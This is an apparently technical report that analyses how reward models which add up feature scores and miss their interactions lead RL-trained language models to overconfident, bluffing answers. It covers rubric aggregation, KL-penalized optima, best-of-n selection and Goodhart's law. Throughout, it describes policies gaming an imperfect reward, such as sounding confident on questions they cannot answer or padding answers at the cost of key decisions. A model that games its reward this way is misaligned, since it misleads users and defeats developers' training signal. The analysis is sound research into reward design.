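# Optimizing against reward models that add features up and miss their interactions

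## Reward models, features and interactions

A reward model is a learned model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers of language models use this score as a stand-in for quality and train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The score that training increases is called the proxy, and an answer's true value is its actual quality by the standard the developers care about. The proxy can differ from the true value for many reasons, one of which is that the proxy treats quality as a list of separate good features.

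Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is Sydney, stated firmly under a tidy heading, with a paragraph on the city's history. Another is just "Canberra, I think." If a score gives four points for correctness and two each for confidence, formatting and thoroughness, the Sydney answer gets six points and the Canberra answer gets four.

The Sydney answer is confident, well formatted and thorough, and the grader scored each of these features correctly (a feature is any property of an answer that a grader can score by itself). The error comes from adding the scores, which lets six points for manner outweigh four points for substance. The sum also includes the same two points for confidence whether the answer is right or wrong, although confidence makes a wrong answer worse, because a hedge would have prompted the user to check. This kind of score is called an additive reward: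 a weighted sum of separate feature scores with no term for combinations.

### How training uses the score

Most reward models start from paired comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, links those picks to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model, attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single score r, and train the combined model by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over pairs of answers that annotators have compared. When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that annotators prefer either one is 50%. When one answer leads by a point, the predicted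 chance that they prefer it is about 73%. Both the loss and these predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them.

This procedure doesn't use explicit features. Each pick gives one bit of information about two whole answers, and fitting the model means inferring from many picks which properties drove them. A large network can represent an interaction such as "confidence is good if the answer is right", so whether a trained reward model is additive depends on what it has learned and has to be tested.

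With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to raise the average score while paying a charge for moving away from where it started. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If π₀ is the starting policy and β the size of the charge, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(answer) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

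Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, restate the known solution, in which the ideal optimizer multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. A smaller penalty β means more optimization pressure. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

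Best-of-n selection optimizes against the reward model without updating the policy. Developers draw n answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

For open-ended tasks many developers now use rubrics. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge, which is itself a language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Lambert prints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It has ten criteria, running from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to engaging language. Something then has to turn ten verdicts into one reward, a step known as aggregation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

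R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights), clipped to lie between 0 and 1,

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and a negative weight marks behaviour to avoid. So with rubrics there is usually no empirical question about additivity. The designers wrote the sum themselves.

In another of Lambert's examples, a prompt for generating science rubrics, adding up the scores can easily contradict the criteria. The prompt defines an "essential" criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, and then asks for a weight between 1 and 5. When the weights are summed, a response that omits an essential criterion loses at most five points, which it can make up by meeting a few optional criteria.

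### Main effects and an interaction on one table

Take just two features, correctness and confidence, and assign a true value to each of the four combinations.

| Answer | True value | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Right and hedged | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong and confident | −0.4 | −0.15 |

The true values are invented for illustration, but their order matches the one that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) prescribe in *One Bias After Another* for an unbiased reward model on tasks within its competence.

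Suppose the four combinations are equally common, so the mean value is 0.25. A feature's main effect is the change in value when that feature changes, averaged over the other feature. Right answers average 0.7 and wrong ones −0.2, so the main effect of correctness is 0.9. Confident answers average 0.3 and hedged ones 0.2, so the main effect of confidence is 0.1.

Confidence adds 0.6 to the value of right answers and subtracts 0.4 from the value of wrong ones, so the 0.1 does not describe its effect on any actual answer. The difference between these effects, 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, is the interaction, the part of the value that depends on the combination of features and that no sum of main effects can reproduce.

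The last column of the table gives the closest fit a sum can achieve, calculated by ordinary least squares. Each score is the mean plus or minus half of each main effect, where the halves are 0.45 for correctness and 0.05 for confidence. The fit misses every cell by exactly 0.25, yet it explains 77% of the variance in true value, nearly all of it through correctness, and ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly. Its one mistake is to score confident wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. A developer who checked this score on all six pairs would report 83% accuracy and might reasonably be satisfied with it.

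No choice of weights lets an additive reward model rank confident and hedged answers correctly in every case. The confident answer should score higher when both are right and lower when both are wrong, but an additive model puts the same gap between them either way. A positive weight on confidence therefore misranks the wrong answers, a negative weight misranks the right ones, and a weight of zero produces a tie in both cases.

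Learning from comparisons instead of values doesn't help either. If annotators chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the true values as scores, they would prefer the hedged wrong answer to the confident one 60% of the time. An additive score fitted to such choices, with all six pairs equally common, has effects of about 0.87 and 0.10 and the same reversal. It predicts that annotators pick the hedged answer a little under half the time. An error of roughly twelve percentage points on an already close comparison is easy to overlook in a large set of human labels.

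Main effects also depend on the mix of answers. If four in five answers are right, and confidence is equally common among right and wrong ones, the average effect of confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If only two in five are right, the effect is zero, and below that share it is negative. The four true values are the same in every case. This matters a good deal once an optimizer starts changing the mix.

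Real reward models show the reversal in the table. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reported that reward models favour high-confidence responses regardless of their quality, which is close to the definition of a main effect with its interaction missing. Fein and colleagues later tested five reward models on four sets of questions, comparing each wrong answer with the same answer prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In 19 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, the reward model preferred the direct version more often than not. This result alone does not settle the cause, because a reward model that captured the interaction would make the same choice if it mistook the wrong answer for a right one.

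### Three ways a conjunction fails

Many requirements are conjunctions, which an answer meets only when it has several features together. In the simplest case, an answer has two parts and is worth 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The interaction is 1.0, as large as in the confidence table, but the best additive fit now gives 0.75 to the complete answer, 0.25 to each half-complete one and −0.25 to the empty one. This fit reverses no rankings, but it scores a half-complete answer above an empty one, though both are worth 0. The problems this causes depend on how the parts relate, and different problems need different repairs.

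Compensation occurs when a response makes up for a missing part by scoring well elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives an example from medical advice. When scores are summed, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn as much as a reminder to stay hydrated, though only the decision takes clinical reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly notes that a weighted sum lets strong performance on additional criteria offset failures on essential ones.

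Wang and colleagues give an example in which two reward models score answers on two properties, say helpfulness and harmlessness, and "good" means better than a reference answer. The first answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each property. The second has a 0.45 chance on one and 0.99 on the other. When these probabilities are converted to Bradley-Terry scores and added, both answers total about 4.4. Yet if the two judgements are independent, the chance of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second. The sum therefore gives the same score to an answer that is probably good on both properties and one that probably falls short on at least one.

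*Some features should count only when another holds.* Confidence, in the table, is an especially bad case because its value changes sign instead of dropping to zero. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in rubrics in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. Credit for using evidence should shrink when the answer's factual grounding fails, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply mainly when the answer gives clinical advice. A flat sum counts both regardless. A more accurate judge would not fix this error because, as Lv and colleagues stress, the judge may already be right about every criterion, since the evidence is there and the disclaimer is absent.

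An answer can contain every part that the criteria reward and still fail because the parts don't connect. For example, it may make a true claim and cite a real paper that is about something else. This answer passes "makes a true claim" and "cites a real source", and it still passes if both are required at once, because neither criterion covers whether the paper supports the claim. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a related case from a trained policy, whose answer to a medical emergency doesn't mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters of other material. A criterion that checked only whether the answer recommends emergency care would pass it, even though a frightened reader may never reach that advice.

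Wang and colleagues point out that separate rewards give only the probability that each property holds by itself. The probability that all of them hold may depend on interactions, so it cannot in general be recovered from the separate rewards. Their own method for combining rewards gets around this by assuming that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgements on different properties are independent. That assumption may be tolerable for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it is not much use for a claim and its citation.

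### Additive in which features?

A score is additive only relative to some list of features. Write *right* and *confident* as variables equal to 1 or 0, and the four true values in the table obey

value = 0.4 · right − 0.4 · confident + 1.0 · right · confident.

If we treat the product in the last term as a third feature, "right and confident", the formula is a plain weighted sum that fits every cell exactly. So one can fairly object that a missed interaction is just an omitted feature.

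The objection is formally correct, but the two kinds of omission look very different to whoever writes the list. A careful reader can spot that a rubric for a research question has no criterion about sources. A missing product of two criteria is harder to spot, because every item the reader would look for is there, and the judge may be scoring each of them accurately. There are also many products to consider, since twenty yes-or-no criteria yield 190 pairs and over a million combinations of two or more. The citation case is harder still, because "the source supports the claim" is not a product of anything on the list, so somebody has to think of it.

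Designers can write some combinations of features into a reward by hand. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, counts each group only when all of its criteria hold, and then adds up the groups. The resulting reward is no longer additive in the criteria, but it is still additive in the groups, so an answer that fails one group can make up the points in another.

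## What an optimizer does to a score that adds features up

An additive reward model can score confidence correctly on average and still reward it in every wrong answer. The harm depends on how strongly training optimizes the score and on which answers the policy can give. When training uses a KL penalty, the effect of a missing interaction follows from a short formula for the optimal policy.

### The policy that training aims for

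For one prompt, training starts from π₀ and looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(answer) · r(answer) − β · Σ π(answer) · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where the sums run over all possible answers. Suppose π is already the best policy, and move a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The total cannot rise, and it cannot rise if the sliver moves the other way, so both answers must give the same marginal return. This means that r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

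π(answer) = π₀(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and adds that the solution is unique, because the KL term makes the objective strictly concave.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the starting policy acts as a prior belief about what to answer and e^(r/β) acts as the evidence.

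*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, optimize substitutes for the KL-penalized objective. Real training therefore only approximates the optimum the formula gives, and may stop short of it or miss it.

### Why the odds ratio stays put

The answers to a prompt fall into four cells, one for each combination of correctness and confidence. If the reward depends only on these two features, every answer in a cell has the same reward, so training multiplies the cell's probability by a single factor. The best additive fit to the four-cell table gives these factors before rescaling:

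| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | e^(0.75/β) | e^(0.65/β) |
| Wrong | e^(−0.15/β) | e^(−0.25/β) |

The odds of a feature are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The odds ratio between two features measures how closely they go together. For correctness and confidence it is

P(right, confident) · P(wrong, hedged) / (P(right, hedged) · P(wrong, confident)),

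or the odds of confidence among right answers divided by the odds of confidence among wrong ones. A value of 1 means that confidence carries no information about correctness.

Training multiplies this ratio by e^((0.75 − 0.25 − 0.65 + 0.15)/β). The exponent is zero, so training leaves the ratio unchanged at every β. The same is true for any additive reward. The weight on correctness multiplies both "right" cells by the same factor, and the weight on confidence does the same to both "confident" cells. Each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels.

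With the true values as the reward, the exponent is (1.0 + 0.0 − 0.4 + 0.4)/β. The sum in parentheses is the interaction, 1.0, so the log of the odds ratio rises by interaction/β. At β = 0.1, the odds ratio grows by a factor of about 22,000. A policy that reached this optimum would sound confident when right and hedge when wrong. Training on the additive fit makes the policy more confident in both cases and does not strengthen the link between its confidence and its correctness.

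This result is derived from the formula rather than observed in a trained model, but the algebra behind it is well established. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) credits the invariance to the statistician Yule, who discussed it in 1912. Lin (2026), in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*, proves it along with its converse: if two tables with no empty cells have the same odds ratio, reweighting the rows and columns separately can turn one into the other. For training, the converse implies that a KL-penalized optimum keeps the starting odds ratio only if the reward is additive in the two features. Lin also shows that the odds ratio and the overall frequency of each feature determine the whole table. Developers can therefore reach any pair of frequencies by changing the weights of an additive reward, but they cannot change the odds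 ratio that way.

*PoEM* (2026) uses a related property to predict the outcome of training from existing policies. If a separate policy is trained on each reward, multiplying together the changes each made to the starting policy, with suitable weights, gives the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. Training on a sum of features therefore adds nothing beyond what training on each feature separately would supply.

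Confidence can become less informative even when the odds ratio stays the same. Suppose the starting policy is confident in 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, an odds ratio of 4. After training on the additive fit at β = 0.05, the shares are 97% and 88%. The odds ratio is still 4, but the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 9. A confident answer used to multiply a reader's odds that the answer is right by 1.6, and now multiplies them by 1.1. Hedges become slightly more informative, multiplying the odds that the answer is wrong by 3.6 instead of 2.5, but the policy now hedges on only 12% of its wrong answers.

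With more than two features, an additive reward leaves even more of the policy's structure unchanged. Lin writes the logarithm of each cell's probability as a sum of terms, one for each feature, each pair, each triple and so on, and shows that reweighting features separately changes only the single-feature terms. For a rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria, an additive reward can change ten terms but not the other 1,013. These fixed terms describe how two features are related when all the others are held constant, so the overall odds ratio between two features can still change as a third becomes more common. For example, if confidence tracks correctness better in long answers than in short ones, a reward for length will slightly improve how well confidence tracks correctness overall, even though the reward has no term for that relationship.

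The result also requires the reward to be exactly a sum. The standard rubric formula clips its total at zero, which can create interactions between features in very poor answers when some weights are negative. If all the weights are positive, the total stays between 0 and 1, so the clipping has no effect.

Best-of-n selection doesn't preserve the odds ratio, and for this table it makes matters worse. Suppose a policy is right half the time and, independently, confident half the time, and we keep whichever of two draws has the higher additive score. Among the kept answers, 58% of the right ones are confident, compared with 75% of the wrong ones. A wrong answer can win only if both draws are wrong, and selection then favors the more confident of the two. With four draws, the shares rise to 73% and 94%. So selecting on an additive score can make confidence a sign that an answer is wrong, even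 if confidence was unrelated to correctness before selection.

### Prompts the policy cannot answer

The damage is easiest to see on prompts where the policy has no realistic chance of a right answer, because training can then change only how confident its wrong answers are. The additive fit scores confident wrong answers 0.1 above hedged ones. If the policy starts out confident half the time, training on that fit moves the odds of confidence from 1 to e^(0.1/β). The true values put confident wrong answers 0.4 below hedged ones, so training on them would move the odds from 1 to e^(−0.4/β).

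| β | Share confident, additive fit (right or wrong answers) | Share confident, true values (wrong answers) | Share confident, true values (right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 40% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 99% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

The additive fit has only one column because it pushes the policy equally in both cases. At β = 0.1, the policy bluffs on 73% of the questions it cannot answer if the reward model omits the interaction, and on 2% if the reward model includes it.

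On these unanswerable prompts, the mean true value falls from −0.2 to −0.4 as the policy moves to answering confidently every time. On answerable prompts, which the policy always gets right, the same change raises the mean from 0.7 to 1.0. Each additional percentage point of confident answers adds 0.006 to the mean on answerable prompts and subtracts 0.004 on unanswerable ones, so the overall mean falls if more than 60% of prompts are unanswerable. The proxy rises on every prompt, so a developer watching the average reward would see it improve by the same 0.05 whether the policy was getting better or worse.

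Most training sets fall below the 60% threshold, so average quality can improve throughout training even as the policy stops answering "I don't know" to unanswerable prompts. If 30% of prompts are unanswerable, for example, the average true value rises from 0.43 to 0.58, while the answers to those 30% become twice as bad. A policy trained on the true values would reach 0.70.

A mixture of prompts can also produce the usual curve of over-optimization, in which the true value rises at first and then falls. Suppose the policy is never correct on 70% of the prompts, is correct half the time on the other 30%, and starts out confident half the time on all of them. The mean true value is −0.065. Training on the additive fit raises it to 0.054 at β = 0.2, but only to 0.032 at β = 0.05, and it approaches 0.02 as the penalty β goes to zero. The weight on correctness is 0.9, so most of the benefit comes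 under mild optimization pressure. The weight on confidence is only 0.1, so its effects come later, when there is little correctness left to gain.

On the unanswerable prompts, even the mildest optimization pressure lowers true value. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the change in the average of any quantity under the KL-penalized optimum equals its covariance with e^(r/β) under the starting policy, divided by Z. When the pressure is low, this is roughly the quantity's covariance with the reward itself, divided by β. True value therefore falls from the start, because its covariance with the additive score is negative among wrong answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, however little information about the true reward a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some level of KL-limited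 pressure do better than having no information at all. This theorem does not guarantee that every proxy has a helpful range of pressure, and the additive fit has none on unanswerable prompts.

How many prompts count as unanswerable depends on the training method. At β = 0.1, the additive fit multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁹, or about 8,100. In the ideal optimum, a policy that starts out right one time in a hundred ends up right about 99% of the time, and only prompts with a far smaller starting chance of a right answer remain unanswerable. Actual training can reinforce only the answers it samples. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* drew eight answers per prompt at each step. If a policy is right one time in a thousand, eight draws include a right answer less than 1% of the time, and in the other groups the answers differ only in manner.

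Those runs used GRPO, which can make the problem worse because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight wrong answers, four confident and four hedged, the additive scores of −0.15 and −0.25 become +1 and −1. The scores in a group of eight confident answers, four right and four wrong, also become +1 and −1, although the raw scores differ by 0.9 instead of 0.1. GRPO therefore pushes the policy towards bluffing when every answer is wrong as strongly as it pushes it towards correctness when half the answers are right. By default the runs also had no KL penalty, which could have offset the push towards bluffing by penalizing movement away from the starting policy.

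### Equal credit for unequal effort

Sums cause trouble even when every feature is desirable in every answer. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ and all the weights are positive, its expected rubric reward is

Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Raising any pᵢ by one percentage point raises the reward by one hundredth of that criterion's share of the total weight. This rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet or on whether the answer meets any of the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the easiest criteria to meet are the rational target for a policy that maximizes expected reward. It presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof about where the optimizer converges.

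Suppose, for example, that an answer to a medical question can use ten units of effort, where effort stands for length, reasoning or anything else in limited supply. Deciding correctly how urgently the patient needs care takes six units, and each of five pieces of general advice takes two. Every item earns one point. An answer that uses all ten units on advice earns five points, while one that makes the decision and adds two pieces of advice earns three. The answer with the highest additive score therefore leaves out the decision, which the patient needed most.

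Developers can fix this example by raising the weight on the decision above three points, but the fix holds only for this budget and these effort requirements. The weight must exceed four in a harder case where the decision takes eight units, and five where it takes all ten. A single weight has to cover every case. Adding ten short reminders that take one unit each doubles the three thresholds to six, eight and ten. With the original list and 16 units of effort, any positive weight works because the answer can include everything.

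Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, present a general model of how a policy allocates effort, adapted from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economics work on employees with several tasks. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among dimensions of quality, each of which improves with effort at a diminishing rate. At the optimum, the last unit of effort yields the same weighted return in every dimension that receives any. A dimension receives no effort if its first unit would yield less than this common return. Wang and Huang give formatting as an example of a dimension that takes little effort to improve, and factual accuracy as one that takes a lot.

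Wang and Huang's main theorem, though, concerns dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. They take the designer's true objective to be a weighted sum, so in their model a reward that covered every dimension with the right weights would cause no distortion. They extend their qualitative results to any strictly increasing, strictly concave objective. This still excludes the four-cell table, which isn't strictly increasing because confidence lowers the value of a wrong answer. They do allow for combinations in one case, when a policy uses several tools. They count the interaction between each pair of tools as an extra dimension of quality, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. In their terms, a missed interaction is a dimension that the evaluation doesn't cover.

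Equal credit alone leads an optimizer to neglect a hard criterion, but not to meet it less often than before. If the criteria are independent under the starting policy, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of meeting each one by e^(w/β), so the hard ones also improve, but from a low base. A rewarded feature becomes rarer only if it competes with something that adds more to the score.

Suppose half of a policy's answers contain five pieces of padding and the other half are short. The key decision is clear in 10% of the padded answers and 70% of the short ones, or 40% overall. The reward gives one point for a clear decision and one for each piece of padding. Training at β = 1 raises the share of clear decisions to 23% among padded answers and 86% among short ones. But nearly all answers are now padded, so the overall share falls from 40% to 24%, even though the reward favors clear decisions.

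### When an additive score does no harm

As the KL penalty shrinks, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the answers with the highest proxy score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this fact to compare two sets of weights on the same criteria, one used in training and one used in judging. If the two sets give different best answers, a small enough penalty makes the policy score strictly lower on the judging weights than it could. The same reasoning applies when the true value isn't a weighted sum at all. When the penalty is very small, the result depends on the true value of the proxy's top-ranked answer, and errors further down the ranking stop mattering.

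Suppose every feature has a positive weight, and the policy can produce an answer with all the features, which is also the best answer by the true standard. That answer then gets the highest additive score too, however large the interactions are. One example is a two-part answer that is worthless unless both parts are present. The best additive fit overrates answers with only one part, but strong training still ends at the complete answer. If the four combinations start out equally common, 98.7% of answers are complete at β = 0.1, compared with 99.99% for a policy trained on the true values.

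The four-cell table also meets these conditions on any prompt that the policy can answer, because "right and confident" is at the top of both rankings. The failure occurs only when a constraint puts the best combination out of reach, such as a question beyond the policy's ability or a budget too small for every feature. A developer who tests an additive reward only on easy prompts will therefore miss the failure.

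The proxy can also be harmless when the best combination is out of reach, as long as the proxy ranks the best remaining answer first. In the medical example, a weight above three on the decision achieves this for the stated costs. No single weight on confidence can do this for both right and wrong answers.

A good starting policy also offers some protection, because additive training preserves the policy's existing associations between features. If a policy starts out confident in only 1% of its wrong answers, training on the additive fit raises this share to about 3% at β = 0.1 and 7% at β = 0.05. These shares are small compared with 73% and 88%, but the protection weakens as optimization pressure increases, and at β = 0.02 the share reaches 60%.

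Some developers transform each score before adding, which helps with some conjunctions but not with confidence. Wang and colleagues pass each reward through a function that flattens out at high scores and drops steeply at low ones. In their example, a plain sum scores two answers equally, while the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the better one by about 1.8. But the transformed scores are still added, so for two yes-or-no features, each with its own score, any finite transformation is equivalent to a new pair of weights and does not change the odds ratio.

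### Scores that leave out whole attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a well-known theoretical result about proxies that leave out some of the attributes people care about, rather than interactions between them. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U increases with each of them. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J < L of these attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

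If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

The minimum where optimization ends might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when the loss has no limit. Their condition is that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy that increases with its attributes eventually takes true utility to u or below, for any u, however low. They also prove that if the condition doesn't hold, this guarantee fails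 for some incomplete proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's running example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement and no attribute can go below zero, optimization raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1. They plot the results for every pair of attributes the proxy might contain, and in every case true utility eventually falls below its starting value.

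Utility in this example is a sum with no interactions, so a proxy that added up all four attributes would be perfect. The paper's sufficient condition for unlimited loss also assumes that utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. The additive reward models in this report have a different defect, because they include all the attributes but the true value isn't a sum.

The exchange argument weakens when every attribute has a positive weight, because lowering any attribute now lowers the score. The optimizer gives up an attribute only when using the freed resources elsewhere raises the score by more. The loss in true value can still be unlimited. Suppose two attributes can total at most 10, and the true value is the level of the weaker one. The best state is 5 and 5. If the proxy gives the first attribute a weight of 1.1 and the second a weight of 1, every unit moved from the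 second to the first raises the score by 0.1. The optimizer moves all it can, and the true value falls to the lowest level the second attribute can reach. If that attribute has no minimum, the loss is unlimited, even though the proxy includes both attributes and weights them almost equally.

For yes-or-no features, the loss has a limit because there are only finitely many combinations. On an unanswerable prompt in the four-cell table, optimizing the additive proxy loses at most 0.4 compared with hedging. We can therefore learn little about a rubric reward from results about unbounded loss, beyond the direction of the error. The loss on a single prompt can still be serious if the worst combination is, for example, confident and wrong advice about an emergency.

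Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, updating the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person chooses the attributes that matter most in the current state and gives the robot a proxy that is accurate near that state. They prove that if the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources, utility improves at each step until the most important attributes are about equally valuable at the margin. The equivalent for a reward model would be to refit the weights as the policy changes. This would at least capture how the average effect of confidence changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. But one set of local weights is enough in their model because the world is in one state at a time. A language model answers some prompts correctly and others incorrectly under the same reward, and no single weight on confidence suits both groups, however often developers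 refit it.

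## How this differs from optimizing a noisy score

Reward models also make errors unrelated to how features combine. For example, an annotator might click on the wrong answer, or a judge might give one of two equally good answers an extra point. Developers usually deal with this noise by collecting more labels or averaging several judges. Neither remedy adds a missing interaction to the reward model, and averaging can strengthen a preference for confident wrong answers.

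### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, then selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive errors, so the winner's true value is lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

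Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a region where the relationship seen earlier between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship itself changes there. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. In other cases the relationship is the same everywhere, but the proxy was too simple a model of it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency.

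In causal Goodhart, somebody intervenes on the proxy, or on something that influences it, and the goal doesn't change with it. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise pupils' scores on two tests and weaken the correlation between those scores. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, as in the (possibly invented) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

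A missing interaction is a case of model insufficiency. Manheim and Garrabrant's example from machine learning is a model that omits higher-order polynomial terms because they are small in the observed data. In the four-cell table, an additive score also omits a second-order term, 1.0 · right · confident.

The training data may contain no evidence of this term. Suppose they include no confident wrong answers. An additive score can then fit the other three combinations perfectly, with 0.4 points for correctness and 0.6 for confidence. It gives a confident wrong answer 0.6, which is more than a hedged right answer gets and a full point above the true value of −0.4. Testing on data that also lack confident wrong answers would not reveal the error. If a policy starts out confident in 1% of its wrong answers, the KL-penalized optimum for this score at β = 0.1 is confident on 80% of the prompts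 it cannot answer. An additive score fitted to all four combinations would raise the share to only 3%.

But "extremal" is a misleading name for the failure in the full table. The four combinations are equally common there, and the additive score already ranks two ordinary wrong answers in the wrong order, so an optimizer can find the error without reaching an unusual region. The failure isn't causal Goodhart either, since confidence does make right answers better. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together. A reward model could also overvalue confidence because knowledgeable writers tend to sound sure.

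*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the regressional form of Goodhart's law doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The objection has some force here, because ordinary noise makes the selected answer less good than its score suggests, while a missing interaction can make it worse than an answer picked at random.

### Best-of-16 with a noisy judge

Suppose an answer's true value V and the judge's error E are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is U = V + E. We draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest U.

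The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning proxy score averages 2.50. The expected true value of an answer with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = u / 2.

The winner's true value therefore averages 1.25. Half of its lead is luck, but it is still well above the average answer, whose true value is 0.

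If we average four judges with independent errors, the error variance falls from 1 to 1/4. Then 80% of any lead reflects a difference in true value, and the winner's true value rises to 1.58. With a perfect judge, it would be 1.77.

| Answers drawn | Proxy score, one judge | True value, one judge | True value, four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
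| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.90 |

The gap between proxy and true value widens with every row, but the true value never falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove a general version of the formula, which also holds approximately when the error isn't normally distributed but stays within narrow bounds. They conclude that if this were the only form of Goodhart's law involved, true value would always rise with the proxy.

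The same holds for training under a KL penalty. The optimal policy raises the mean true value by 1/β and the mean proxy by 2/β, at a KL divergence of 1/β² from the starting policy. Averaging four judges gives the same 1/β gain in true value at a lower divergence of 0.625/β².

### Best-of-16 with an additive judge

If the policy cannot answer a prompt and half of its wrong answers are confident, 16 draws will almost certainly include a confident one. A judge that applies the additive fit without noise will pick it, and the mean true value falls from −0.2 to −0.4.

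If four judges have all learned the same additive score, their average is that same score, and it still misses the true value by 0.25 in every cell.

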